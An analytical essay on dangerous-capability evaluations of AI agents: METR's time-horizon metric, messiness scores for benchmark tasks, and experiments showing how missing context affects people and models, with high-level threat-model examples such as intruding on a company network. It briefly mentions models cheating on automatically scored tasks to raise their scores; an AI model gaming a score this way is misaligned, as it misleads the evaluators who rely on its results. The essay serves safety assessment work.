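# Messiness and Missing Context: How Benchmark Tasks Differ from Real Hazardous Work

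## What a tidy timed task measures and what real operations add

Dangerous-capability assessments test whether an AI system could carry out, or help a person carry out, a seriously harmful operation, such as sabotaging a power company's computers or making a biological weapon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading AI developers have committed to using such measurements to set their safeguards. Assessors cannot run the real operation, so they give benchmark tasks to AI agents (language models that can use tools, such as a command line, and work through many steps unaided) in an isolated computer environment. They then need a way to relate the results to the real operation, and one way is to compare how long the task and the operation would take a person.

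### From a harmful operation to a number of hours

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who would cause it, with what means, and through which actions. For an attack on a company's network, the steps might be finding out which machines face the internet, gaining a first foothold, getting administrator's rights, and copying or destroying the data that matters. Analysts split the operation into steps because they can't measure whether an AI could carry out the whole operation, but single steps often resemble benchmark tasks. Splitting also shows which steps are hardest, which matters because the operation fails if any step it needs fails.

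Analysts then estimate how long each step would take a skilled person, called the step's human-time equivalent. Hours put very different kinds of work on one scale, and evaluators measure benchmark tasks in hours too, so steps and tasks can be compared. If a step would take a specialist four hours, and an agent usually completes four-hour benchmark tasks, the assessor counts the step as within the agent's reach. Benchmark results can also be linked to threats without using hours. Kwa and colleagues mention an exercise in which cybersecurity experts related scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, directly to the ability to develop malware. Hours appeal largely because they are easy to grasp, but the comparison works only if four hours in the threat model and four hours in the benchmark represent the same difficulty.

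### The time horizon

The agent's side of the comparison comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent's predicted success rate equals some chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues compute it from this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

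Here p is the probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Evaluators measure t by timing people, then run the agent several times on every task and find the h and β that best fit its successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

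For an agent with a 10-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the formula gives odds of success of (h/t)^0.86. On a two-hour task, the odds are 5^0.86, or about 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. The chance falls to 50% on a 10-hour task and 20% on a 50-hour task. This β is realistic for early 2025 models, because Kwa and colleagues found that the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

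Suppose a threat model has three steps of two, four and 10 hours. The same agent has chances of 80%, 69% and 50%, and if the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, it completes all three a little over a quarter of the time. If the analyst treated the operation as one 16-hour task, the formula would give 40%. The estimate therefore depends on how the analyst divides the operation. METR's own tasks are meant to be coherent units that can't be trivially divided, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one 1,000-hour task.

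A 10-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who retries a failed step therefore gains less than the 50% suggests, because the agent may never get that step right.

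### Who sets the hours

METR gets t by timing skilled people, called baseliners, whom it pays to do the tasks. They work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and for most of the longer tasks they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, since human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task usually has about four attempts.

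Many tasks have no usable measurement of how long people take to complete them. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, count 29% of the 228 tasks in the early 2026 suite as relying on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, where threat models need them most. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

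The estimate t also leaves out failed attempts. If a baseliner gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but t doesn't reflect this. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting failures raises agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon, but a comparison with a threat model uses a single horizon.

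### Where horizons stand

Nguyen and Fithian estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In early 2025 Kwa and colleagues put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher's account of her own forecasts, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The interval is wide because the suite had too few long tasks left to tell strong models apart.

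METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), assesses public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the original plot showed the length of task that frontier models can complete doubling every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models were weaker on work that calls for judgement, so a time horizon describes only the kind of work used to measure it. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

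### What the tidy tasks leave out

METR designed its original tasks to be self-contained and fully specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Such clean tasks are fair to people and agents alike, and evaluators can run them hundreds of times. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which they differ from real work:

- A program scores every task. This restricts the form an answer can take and removes much of the need for judgement about what would be useful. An intruder on a real network gets no score and has to decide whether the stolen files are the ones that matter.
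- No task involves other agents, as partners or as rivals, although five tasks ask for code that can withstand an adversary. Real networks have defenders who respond.
- Few tasks make the agent economise on something scarce. A laboratory team may have material for only one or two attempts.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would make it more expensive to collect human times. An intruder who sets off an alarm can lose weeks of work.
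- The surroundings stay still unless the agent acts on them. In a company, staff replace machines and change passwords while the intruder is still at work.

The suite also consists mostly of software tasks. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may differ systematically from those that matter for risk. A 12-hour horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can complete 12-hour laboratory tasks.

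Messiness means the features of real work that clean tasks leave out, such as vague goals, irreversible mistakes and opponents. METR scores a task's messiness by checking it for 16 such features. Organising a wedding is messier than solving a crossword because the couple may be unsure what they want, the caterer may cancel, and nobody can hold the day a second time.

Feedback is information, received during a task, about whether it is going well. A cook gets it by tasting the soup, but a gardener who plants bulbs in October gets none until spring. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle without feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function while probing it sparingly.

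Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, a school caretaker who has worked there for 20 years knows which radiator leaks and which door sticks in wet weather, but an excellent plumber new to the building does not. METR advises reading its "two-hour task" as one that takes two hours for a low-context worker like the plumber, not a high-context worker like the caretaker.

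Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice or from colleagues and is hard to write down. Bakers know by touch when dough has had enough kneading, and a recipe that says "until elastic" helps only those who already know the feel. METR groups tacit knowledge with past conversations and familiarity with a code base, but the difference matters for dangerous work. The caretaker could put most of what he knows into a handover note for an agent to read, while the baker could not.

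### Two questions that often get merged

The claim that real operations are messier than benchmarks is separate from the claim that agents are less dangerous than their time horizons suggest.

One claim is that an agent succeeds less often on a messy job than on a tidy one that takes a person the same number of hours. If so, the formula's h, measured on tidy tasks, is too high for messy work. The other claim is that a real step takes a person longer than the tidy version an analyst times to estimate its length. If so, t is too low. The person doing the tidy version does not wait for replies, search for the right contact, hide from anyone or redo work that turned out to be useless.

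The two claims are easy to confuse because the formula uses only the ratio of h to t, so halving h gives the same prediction as doubling t. But they need different evidence. Testing the claim about agents requires comparing their success on messy and clean tasks of equal length, while the claim about people can be settled just by timing people. An assessor who lowers h and raises t for the same messiness may be counting it twice.

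Messiness slows people too, sometimes more than it slows agents. Searching thousands of badly named files may take a person a day and an agent a few minutes, so the agent does better than you would predict from the time the job takes a person. In one small METR test, an agent did better after researchers scrambled the file names, while people took longer.

The measured times can also be too long. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert needs, because baseliners start each task without prior context. In METR's own comparison, a software project's maintainers fixed issues many times faster than outside contractors did. A criminal group that has already broken into 50 similar companies and has its own tools ready may need far less time than any baseliner.

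Horizons are measured in newcomers' hours, so an analyst who records a specialist's hours for an operation will make the agent look more capable than it is. Suppose a step takes an experienced specialist two hours and would take a capable newcomer 10. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the estimated chance of success is 50% using the newcomer's time and 80% using the specialist's. This particular error arises even though both times are accurate, and it disappears if the analyst uses newcomers' hours for the operation too.

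How much such errors matter depends on the pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues observe that a constant error in horizons delays a forecast far less than a change in the doubling time does. If horizons double every four months and an operation takes twice as many hours as estimated, models will be able to complete it four months later than the estimate implies. If it takes ten times as many, the delay is a little over a year.

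## Rating benchmark tasks for messiness

METR's tasks are all fairly tidy, but some are messier than others. If messiness hurts agents, they should fail the messier tasks more often than the tasks' length predicts, and researchers can check that with existing results. Kwa and colleagues did this in the March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, and found that agents did clearly worse on messier tasks. A 2026 LessWrong post reported a similar analysis with newer models and a different list of task features, and found almost no effect.

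### How METR scored the tasks

Two contractors and a researcher at METR marked whether each of 16 factors was present in a task. The task's messiness score is the number of factors present. They rated the 97 tasks taken from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. They also rated RE-Bench, a handful of machine learning problems that take a person about eight hours each. They skipped the shortest tasks in METR's suite, which are single steps lasting a few seconds.

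Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to reflect ways real work is systematically harder than their benchmark and to affect agents' performance. The table groups the factors by kind of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Factor | Raters marked it present if |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Real-life source | The task came from a real problem or stood for a complete real job, and nobody had simplified it |
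| | Not purely automatic scoring | A person had to judge part of the result, or the instructions contained a rule that the scoring program did not check |
| | Non-explicit scoring description | The agent could not know exactly what would count, and this left it unsure what to do |
| | Implicit generalizability | An answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring would catch this |
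| Missing information | No provided verification | The agent had no ready-made way to check its answer partway through |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | The agent would struggle to tell whether its own actions had caused an effect |
| | Information seeking | The agent had to find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property accounted for much of the difficulty |
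| Costly errors | Limited resource | Success depended on using up something scarce wisely, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| | Not easily resettable | The agent could not readily get back to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistakes | A weak but qualified person could easily do permanent damage early on |
| Changing surroundings | Dynamic environment | Things that mattered to success changed even if the agent did nothing |
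| | Real-time coordination | The agent had to work with others live, or run several processes at once |
| | Exploited errors | An opponent or hostile program would take advantage of poor play |
| Work on oneself | Self-modification | The agent had to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement | The agent had to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

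In one of METR's examples of difficult counterfactuals, an agent is trying to speed up a system of many computers that sometimes slows down for reasons the instructions don't mention. When the system slows after the agent makes a change, the agent can't easily tell whether the change, heavier traffic or chance was responsible. An intruder has the same problem when a stolen password stops working, because the defenders may have noticed the theft or the password may have expired.

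Implicit generalizability concerns the gap between an instruction's literal requirements and its purpose. For example, someone who wants a good small language model might specify a score it has to reach. An agent could reach that score with a model that takes a minute to generate each token, which is too slow for anyone to want to use.

For the irreversible-mistakes factor, raters imagined a person with the right professional background who was better than only a fifth of their peers. They marked the factor if they thought that person had more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of their time on the task. Raters therefore had to guess how people would behave as well as read the task.

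Each factor adds one point, however much it matters, so a live opponent counts as much as a missing answer-checker. Some factors also tend to occur together. A task that can't be reset probably leaves room for irreversible mistakes, and self-improvement is hard to do without self-modification. A task can therefore get two points for a single difficulty.

Breaking into a defended company network would score at least nine on this checklist. The job is real, no program scores it, and nobody supplies a way to check progress. The intruder has to explore an unfamiliar system, can't restore it to its starting state, and may ruin the operation with one early mistake. Staff keep changing the network, defenders exploit the intruder's errors, and the cause of a failed login is often unclear.

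### What the scores showed

The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details, so no task in the suite is as messy as an ordinary research project or the intrusion above.

To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues calculated an excess success rate for each task, which is the agents' actual success rate minus the rate the time-horizon formula predicts for a task of that length. If the formula predicts 60% and agents manage 45%, the excess success rate is −15 percentage points. The researchers then fitted a straight line relating the HCAST tasks' excess success rates to their messiness scores.

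The slope of the line was −0.081, so each extra factor went with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than predicted from task length. If two tasks each take a person an hour, but one scores 2 and the other 6, the line implies that agents' success rate will be about 32 points lower on the messier one.

The paper is not quite consistent about the units of the drop. Its text gives the drop as 8.1%, and a later appendix defines excess success as a proportion of the predicted rate. But the graph of the messiness results uses the difference between actual and predicted success, so percentage points are the more natural reading. If the formula predicts 50% success, four extra factors would lower it to about 18% with a drop in percentage points, or about 34% with a proportional one.

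Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in excess success (R² = 0.251, a correlation of about −0.5), which is strong for a crude checklist. The 97 tasks come from only 46 families of similar tasks, so the effective sample is smaller, but a correlation this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance even among 46 independent tasks.

Task length leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, also stresses that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. It estimates that leaving this variation out of the model makes horizons at 80% success look roughly ten times too long. Some of the variation is probably random, but Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. The average correlation between models' excess success rates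 was 0.38, compared with 0.71 for raw success rates. Something other than length makes certain tasks hard for many models, and messiness is a reasonable candidate.

Kwa and colleagues read agents' transcripts, which suggest some reasons for this. In one task, the agents had been told that a file in their working directory documented the programming interface they needed, but they typically guessed at the interface's commands first and opened the file only after an error. In a hacking exercise, agents tried one encoding after another on a file in an unknown encoding, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it. The researchers also sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 into categories, and in half of them the model had given up early or submitted an answer without checking it. This habit does little harm when a task comes with a test that the agent can run, but a great deal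 when it doesn't.

### Messier and cleaner tasks improved together

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group and tracked agents' success rates on each. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both groups. Agents did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but the researchers found no sign that progress on them had plateaued or was much slower.

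The parallel trends matter most to forecasters, because a constant gap between clean and messy tasks only delays the date at which agents can do a messy job. They are less useful to an assessor deciding whether today's model can carry out a current threat, because that decision depends on the size of the gap, which parallel trends don't shrink.

Equal gains in percentage points can also mean unequal growth in time horizons, because the formula uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If success rose from 20% to 60% on cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on messier ones, both would gain 40 points, but the odds would rise sixfold on the cleaner tasks and ninefold on the messier ones, so the messier tasks would be catching up. If success instead rose from 40% to 80% on cleaner tasks and from 30% to 70% on messier ones, the messier tasks would fall slightly behind. The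 two trends are therefore similar, but calling them identical would be too strong.

The comparison is also narrow. Messier tasks tend to take longer, and METR had very few short tasks with high messiness scores, so the messier group of sub-hour tasks can't have been very messy. The data also end in May 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, the gap between clean and messy work could have widened after the period Kwa and colleagues studied.

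### Why the slope may be too steep

Kwa and colleagues chose factors for their list that they thought would trouble the models of the time, and every factor should make a task harder. They therefore expect the list to overstate the link between messiness and failure, and any adjustment based on that link to work less well for models released long before or long after their analysis.

The problem is worse because the researchers had already watched agents fail on some of the same tasks, including the two that require guessing a hidden function with few probes. METR lists a cap on verifier queries as an example of a limited resource, and its definition of information seeking mentions probing a novel system, so both tasks would presumably score points on both factors. The regression therefore partly confirms observations that had helped shape the checklist. A fairer test would apply the factors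 unchanged to new tasks, or to models that nobody had seen when the list was written.

The excess success rate is also meant to remove the effect of task length, but it can do so only if the lengths are right. METR's times leave out failed attempts, which often outnumber the successes on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that these times are too short. If an agent with a one-hour horizon attempted a task that METR lists at six hours but that really takes 12, the formula would predict an 18% chance of success for six hours and 11% for 12, using the slope from the earlier examples (β = 0.86). An agent that did exactly as well as expected for the true length would therefore appear to fall seven points short. That is nearly the whole effect of one messiness factor, and the messier tasks are disproportionately the long ones.

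This could happen even among tasks of the same true length. If vague instructions or a limited number of guesses made more baseliners give up, the recorded times would come only from the people who coped best and would be too short for the messy tasks in particular. Part of the 8.1 points would then come from errors in the human times rather than from a weakness of agents.

A total score also can't show which factors lower an agent's chances of success. An intrusion and a research paper could both score nine because of quite different factors. The estimate of 8.1 points is an average over whatever factors were present in METR's tasks. Only five of those tasks involve withstanding an adversary, which is too few to estimate how opponents affect an agent's chances, and opponents are a large part of what makes a live intrusion difficult.

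The line also can't extend far beyond the tasks used to fit it. Kwa and colleagues describe it as a linear approximation for roughly quantifying the effect. If a task of average messiness has a 50% success rate, exactly as its length predicts, adding a little over six messiness factors would take the predicted rate to zero. A research paper with a score of 15 would come out at about −46%. The real relationship must therefore flatten out, but the suite has no tasks in the region where that would happen. For the same reason, simple division isn't enough to turn the 8.1 points into a multiplier on human hours.

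### Newer models and a different checklist

The LessWrong post is about why agents are much stronger at some kinds of work than at others. One popular explanation, which the post's author takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that agents do best on software tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check. The author tested this and several related explanations on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

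The author placed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and had it rate the task on about 25 factors. Several resembled METR's but were scored in the opposite direction, such as whether the agent could check its score with little effort and without limit, whether it could easily recover from errors, and whether success clearly depended on its own actions. The new factors included whether the task resembled what models practise on in training, whether known approaches would be enough, and whether the agent could improve its answer in small steps (hill climbing).

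The measure of difficulty was similar to METR's excess success rate. For each task, the author compared each model's success rate with the rate predicted by its time-horizon curve, then averaged the difference over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. These models are much more capable than those in the first study. The author developed the method on a small subset of tasks, then named the three most promising factors before analysing the full set.

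Easy checking, useful feedback and easy recovery, the three features closest to METR's idea of tidiness, did not reliably predict where agents would do better than expected. Their effects were small, the uncertainty was wide, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Among the other factors, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew passed the author's test of significance, and only barely, on one of three measures.

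The author still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task, and offers several reasons why the analysis might have missed it:

- The tasks are too alike. Nearly all are software, machine learning or cybersecurity problems that a program can score, so the differences between them are small compared with the differences between kinds of work.
- The grading may be poor. Some definitions were vague, GPT-5.4 did not see model solutions, and the author checked only some of its ratings by hand. Yes-or-no answers also throw away differences of degree.
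- The success rates are noisy. METR gives a score of zero to runs in which the model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. Some tasks also depend on websites that may have changed since people did them.
- The human times are imperfect, and a wrong time makes a task look easier or harder for agents than it is.
- Several factors may matter at once and overlap in complicated ways.

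Cheating could hide the benefit of feedback that the author was looking for. A model that can see its score has more opportunity to raise it illegitimately. If that happens often, tasks that are easy to check would get extra zeros, partly canceling out the benefit. The author mentions cheating only as a general source of noise, though, and doesn't report how often it happened.

A flaw in the fitted curves seems less likely to be the main cause. In a March post on how modelling choices affect time horizons, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. With the slope used above, correcting an error of that size lowers the predicted success on a task near the horizon by about five percentage points. Predictions for nearby tasks would fall by similar amounts, so the average would move but the comparison between tidy and untidy tasks would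 change little. The author also tried a different way of calculating the difference between actual and predicted success, and the results barely changed.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies may disagree because messiness made tasks harder for the models of 2023 to 2025 but no longer does for newer ones. That would fit Kwa and colleagues' warning that their factors would lose predictive power on later models. But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, and one of those differences could produce the disagreement by itself.

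METR added up 16 factors, whereas the LessWrong author mostly tested factors one at a time. A total can be strongly related to success even when each factor is only weakly related. If METR's 16 factors were independent and equally important, a correlation of −0.5 for the total would mean a correlation of only −0.125 for each factor (−0.5 divided by the square root of 16). In a sample of 160 tasks, chance alone commonly produces correlations between −0.16 and 0.16, so testing each factor separately would usually find nothing, even if METR's result were exactly right. Real factors overlap, which makes each one's correlation larger, and the author did test a few combinations. Even so, the failure to find individual effects is much weaker evidence against METR's total than it first appears.

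The newer models also left less room for an effect to show. For o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, the formula predicts about a 41% chance of success on a one-hour task, so a helpful feature could raise the result well above the prediction and a harmful one could lower it well below. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the prediction is about 89%. Such a model can beat it by at most 11 points, and it will solve many tasks nearly every time, whether they are messy or clean. METR (2026), in a January note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of time horizons, said that the data were already insufficient for some analyses of subsets of tasks and expressed increasing worry as the suite neared saturation. Rating each task for 25 factors and comparing the groups is an analysis of this kind.

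The two checklists also covered different factors. The later one had none for opponents or for surroundings that change by themselves, two of the features that most clearly separate an intrusion from a coding exercise. METR had revised its suite in January 2026, so the two sets of tasks were probably not identical. The most informative follow-up would be to run the same regression on METR's original 16 ratings for recent models. A smaller slope on tasks that those models still sometimes fail would be evidence that messiness matters less than it did.

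The complaint that the suite is too clean applies to both studies. A narrow range of messiness makes a correlation harder to detect, which helps explain the LessWrong result. METR's slope could still be right for tasks scoring between 0 and 8, but nobody can tell from it what happens at 9 or 12.

The differences are probably larger outside the suite. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark where agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Around that time, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's usual tasks. METR suggested that agents did better on MirrorCode because its tasks come with a precise specification that they can check their work against, or because AI companies train models on similar tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since finishing some weeks-long tasks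 is different from succeeding on half of them. But the gap between hours and weeks is far larger than any difference the LessWrong author was trying to detect within the suite.

Kwa's January note reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks, partly because the models have poor visual perception. Perception is not one of the 16 factors, so this is only weak evidence about messiness as METR defines it. But it shows how much a model's horizon can depend on features that hardly vary among METR's tasks. Judgement may be another such feature. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November 2026 update were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

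Kwa's note also explains why a benchmark of this kind may never be messy enough. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Any task that a program can score can be used for this training. Evaluators who want automatically scored tasks that don't overstate real-world ability would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use. After reading many transcripts, the LessWrong author made a related guess that models do well on tasks that are close to their training or that let them improve step by step, and badly on tasks that need a new approach.

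If that guess is right, the number of messy features in a dangerous operation may be a poor guide to how well an agent would do at it. Agents might do better than the messiness score suggests at a long, untidy operation made up mostly of familiar steps, and worse at a low-scoring one that depends on an idea no model has seen. It is hard to tell these cases apart using ratings of existing benchmarks, because tasks that differ in messiness also differ in length, subject and familiarity. To hold those things constant, researchers have to alter a task and run both versions, as METR did on a small scale when it scrambled one task's file names.

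## Experiments that take context away from people and agents

METR took a task from HCAST in which the worker has to find one fact in nested folders of research documents. The original question was "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" Kwa and colleagues then wrote a messier version. They changed the folder names to random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" or "my_file". They also stopped naming the report and told the worker only that one of the documents contained the answer.

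Baseliners' time rose from 24 minutes to 53. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its runs on the messy version, compared with 34% on the original.

The original question had misled o1, which often searched for the exact words "AR report". The document was named "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed an answer. When the question left out the name, o1 searched more broadly and found the right document more often. The name would probably help a person, who could notice "ARA report" while browsing tidily named folders.

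For o1, which had a 39-minute horizon, the time-horizon formula predicts about a 60% chance of success on a 24-minute task and 43% on a 53-minute one (with β = 0.86, as before). So o1 fell 26 points short of the prediction on the tidy version and exceeded it by seven points on the messy one. This is the opposite of the pattern in the messiness regression.

A single task is enough to refute the claim that removing information always hurts agents more than people, but not to show how often the claim fails. This result also depended on what the document happened to be called. If its name had been "AR report", o1 would probably have done much better on the original version. Kwa and colleagues changed the file names and the question together, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the file names. They ran o1 about a hundred times across the two versions. If they split the runs evenly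 and both versions were equally hard for o1, a 16-point gap would still appear by chance about one time in ten.

### The same repairs by insiders and outsiders

Another way to vary context is to give the same task to different people. Kwa and colleagues collected five recent issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from one of METR's code repositories, and split one in two because it described two unrelated jobs. The issues were real work for METR's staff and were not in the models' training data. The repository's maintainers recorded how long the fixes took them. Contract baseliners attempted four of the six jobs.

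Maintainers then graded every solution as if a colleague had submitted it. A fix scored 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if they had only minor complaints, 0.25 if it needed small changes before they could accept it, and 0 if it was wrong and had to be redone.

| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's grade | o1's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
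| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

Issue 1 consists of an error message from a plotting program that crashed. The message names the stage that failed and a file path that the program couldn't find. Someone who knows the project would probably see at once that the program was trying to save a picture in a folder that didn't exist yet. The maintainer fixed the problem in five minutes, while the contractor took 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix.

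The repair is tiny, so the contractor must have spent most of the other 76 minutes learning things the maintainer already knew. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors often didn't know the project's tools and techniques, and had to find out, for example, what DVC was (a program that runs a project's data processing stage by stage). A contractor also has to work out which file controls the failing stage and how to rerun that stage to check the repair.

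Issue 8 is harder for an outsider to understand. It consists of a short title and one sentence saying that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" does not reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the same data. The maintainer, who knew what weights the project used elsewhere and why they mattered here, finished in 20 minutes. The contractor worked for 113 minutes and submitted work that still needed changes, so a successful repair by a newcomer would take longer than that.

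Kwa and colleagues also ran three models on these issues and found that contractors' times predicted the results better than maintainers' times. The table below gives a rough comparison between the grades the models earned and their average predicted chances of success on the four jobs, calculated with the formula first from the maintainers' times and then from the contractors'.

| Model | Prediction from maintainers' times | Prediction from contractors' times | Average grade earned |
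|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

An average grade isn't quite a success rate, and the calculation assumes the same β for all three models. But no reasonable adjustment would make the maintainers' times fit.

Both sets of times are bad at predicting whether a model will succeed at a single job, which the averages don't show. o1 nearly always fixed two of the four issues and never fixed the other two. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in 10 Python files. A maintainer wrote them in under five minutes, but the models failed in all of about 30 attempts.

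Contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. According to Kwa and colleagues, the models knew the tools and techniques that contractors had to look up, but had trouble with the larger context of a working code base. The contractors' times may therefore match the models' performance partly by luck. A model that got better at handling a large code base could beat those times by a wide margin without improving at programming.

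### Learning the surroundings costs a fixed amount

The contractors' disadvantage varies widely as a ratio, from 5.5 to 18.6, but is much steadier in minutes. Contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than maintainers. We would expect this if an outsider spends a roughly fixed amount of time learning how a project works and then does the job at close to normal speed. Four pairs of times, three of them with the same maintainer's time, are thin evidence for this explanation, but another METR check also supports it.

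SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Human annotators sorted the issues into ranges by how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues converted each range to the geometric mean of its ends, so "under 15 minutes" became 3.9 minutes. When they had baseliners attempt four issues from that group, the issues took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes derived from the label. Two issues labelled one to four hours took between two and three hours each, and their average of 131.6 minutes was close to the expected 120.

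The gap was very large for short fixes and almost absent for long ones. Some of the eightfold difference comes from how METR turned the label into a number, because an issue that takes 14 minutes also belongs in the "under 15 minutes" group. But three of the four fixes took longer than 15 minutes, so the label itself was wrong for the baseliners.

People lose some time to missing context even on METR's clean tasks, which need little of it. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseliner attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port.

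Time estimates that are very wrong for short tasks but nearly right for long ones can distort a trend, because weak models can do only the short tasks. With the annotators' times, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with nearly six and a half minutes on METR's own suite. The stronger o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's suite. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified therefore appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's tasks. METR thinks the annotators' times may explain part of the difference.

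### Shorter and vaguer instructions

Researchers can also take context away from an agent by cutting its instructions. Benchmark builders usually do the opposite. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of difficult software repairs, comes with added requirements that remove ambiguity (*SpecBench*, 2026). People who use coding agents write much less. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 benchmark problems. Of the real requests, 88% described the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

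Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the real requests in content and style, while keeping the code and the correct fix the same. Seven models' solve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The average drop was about nine points for bug fixes and less than four for new features. Agents still had the complete code repository, so they could look up much of what the rewritten requests left out.

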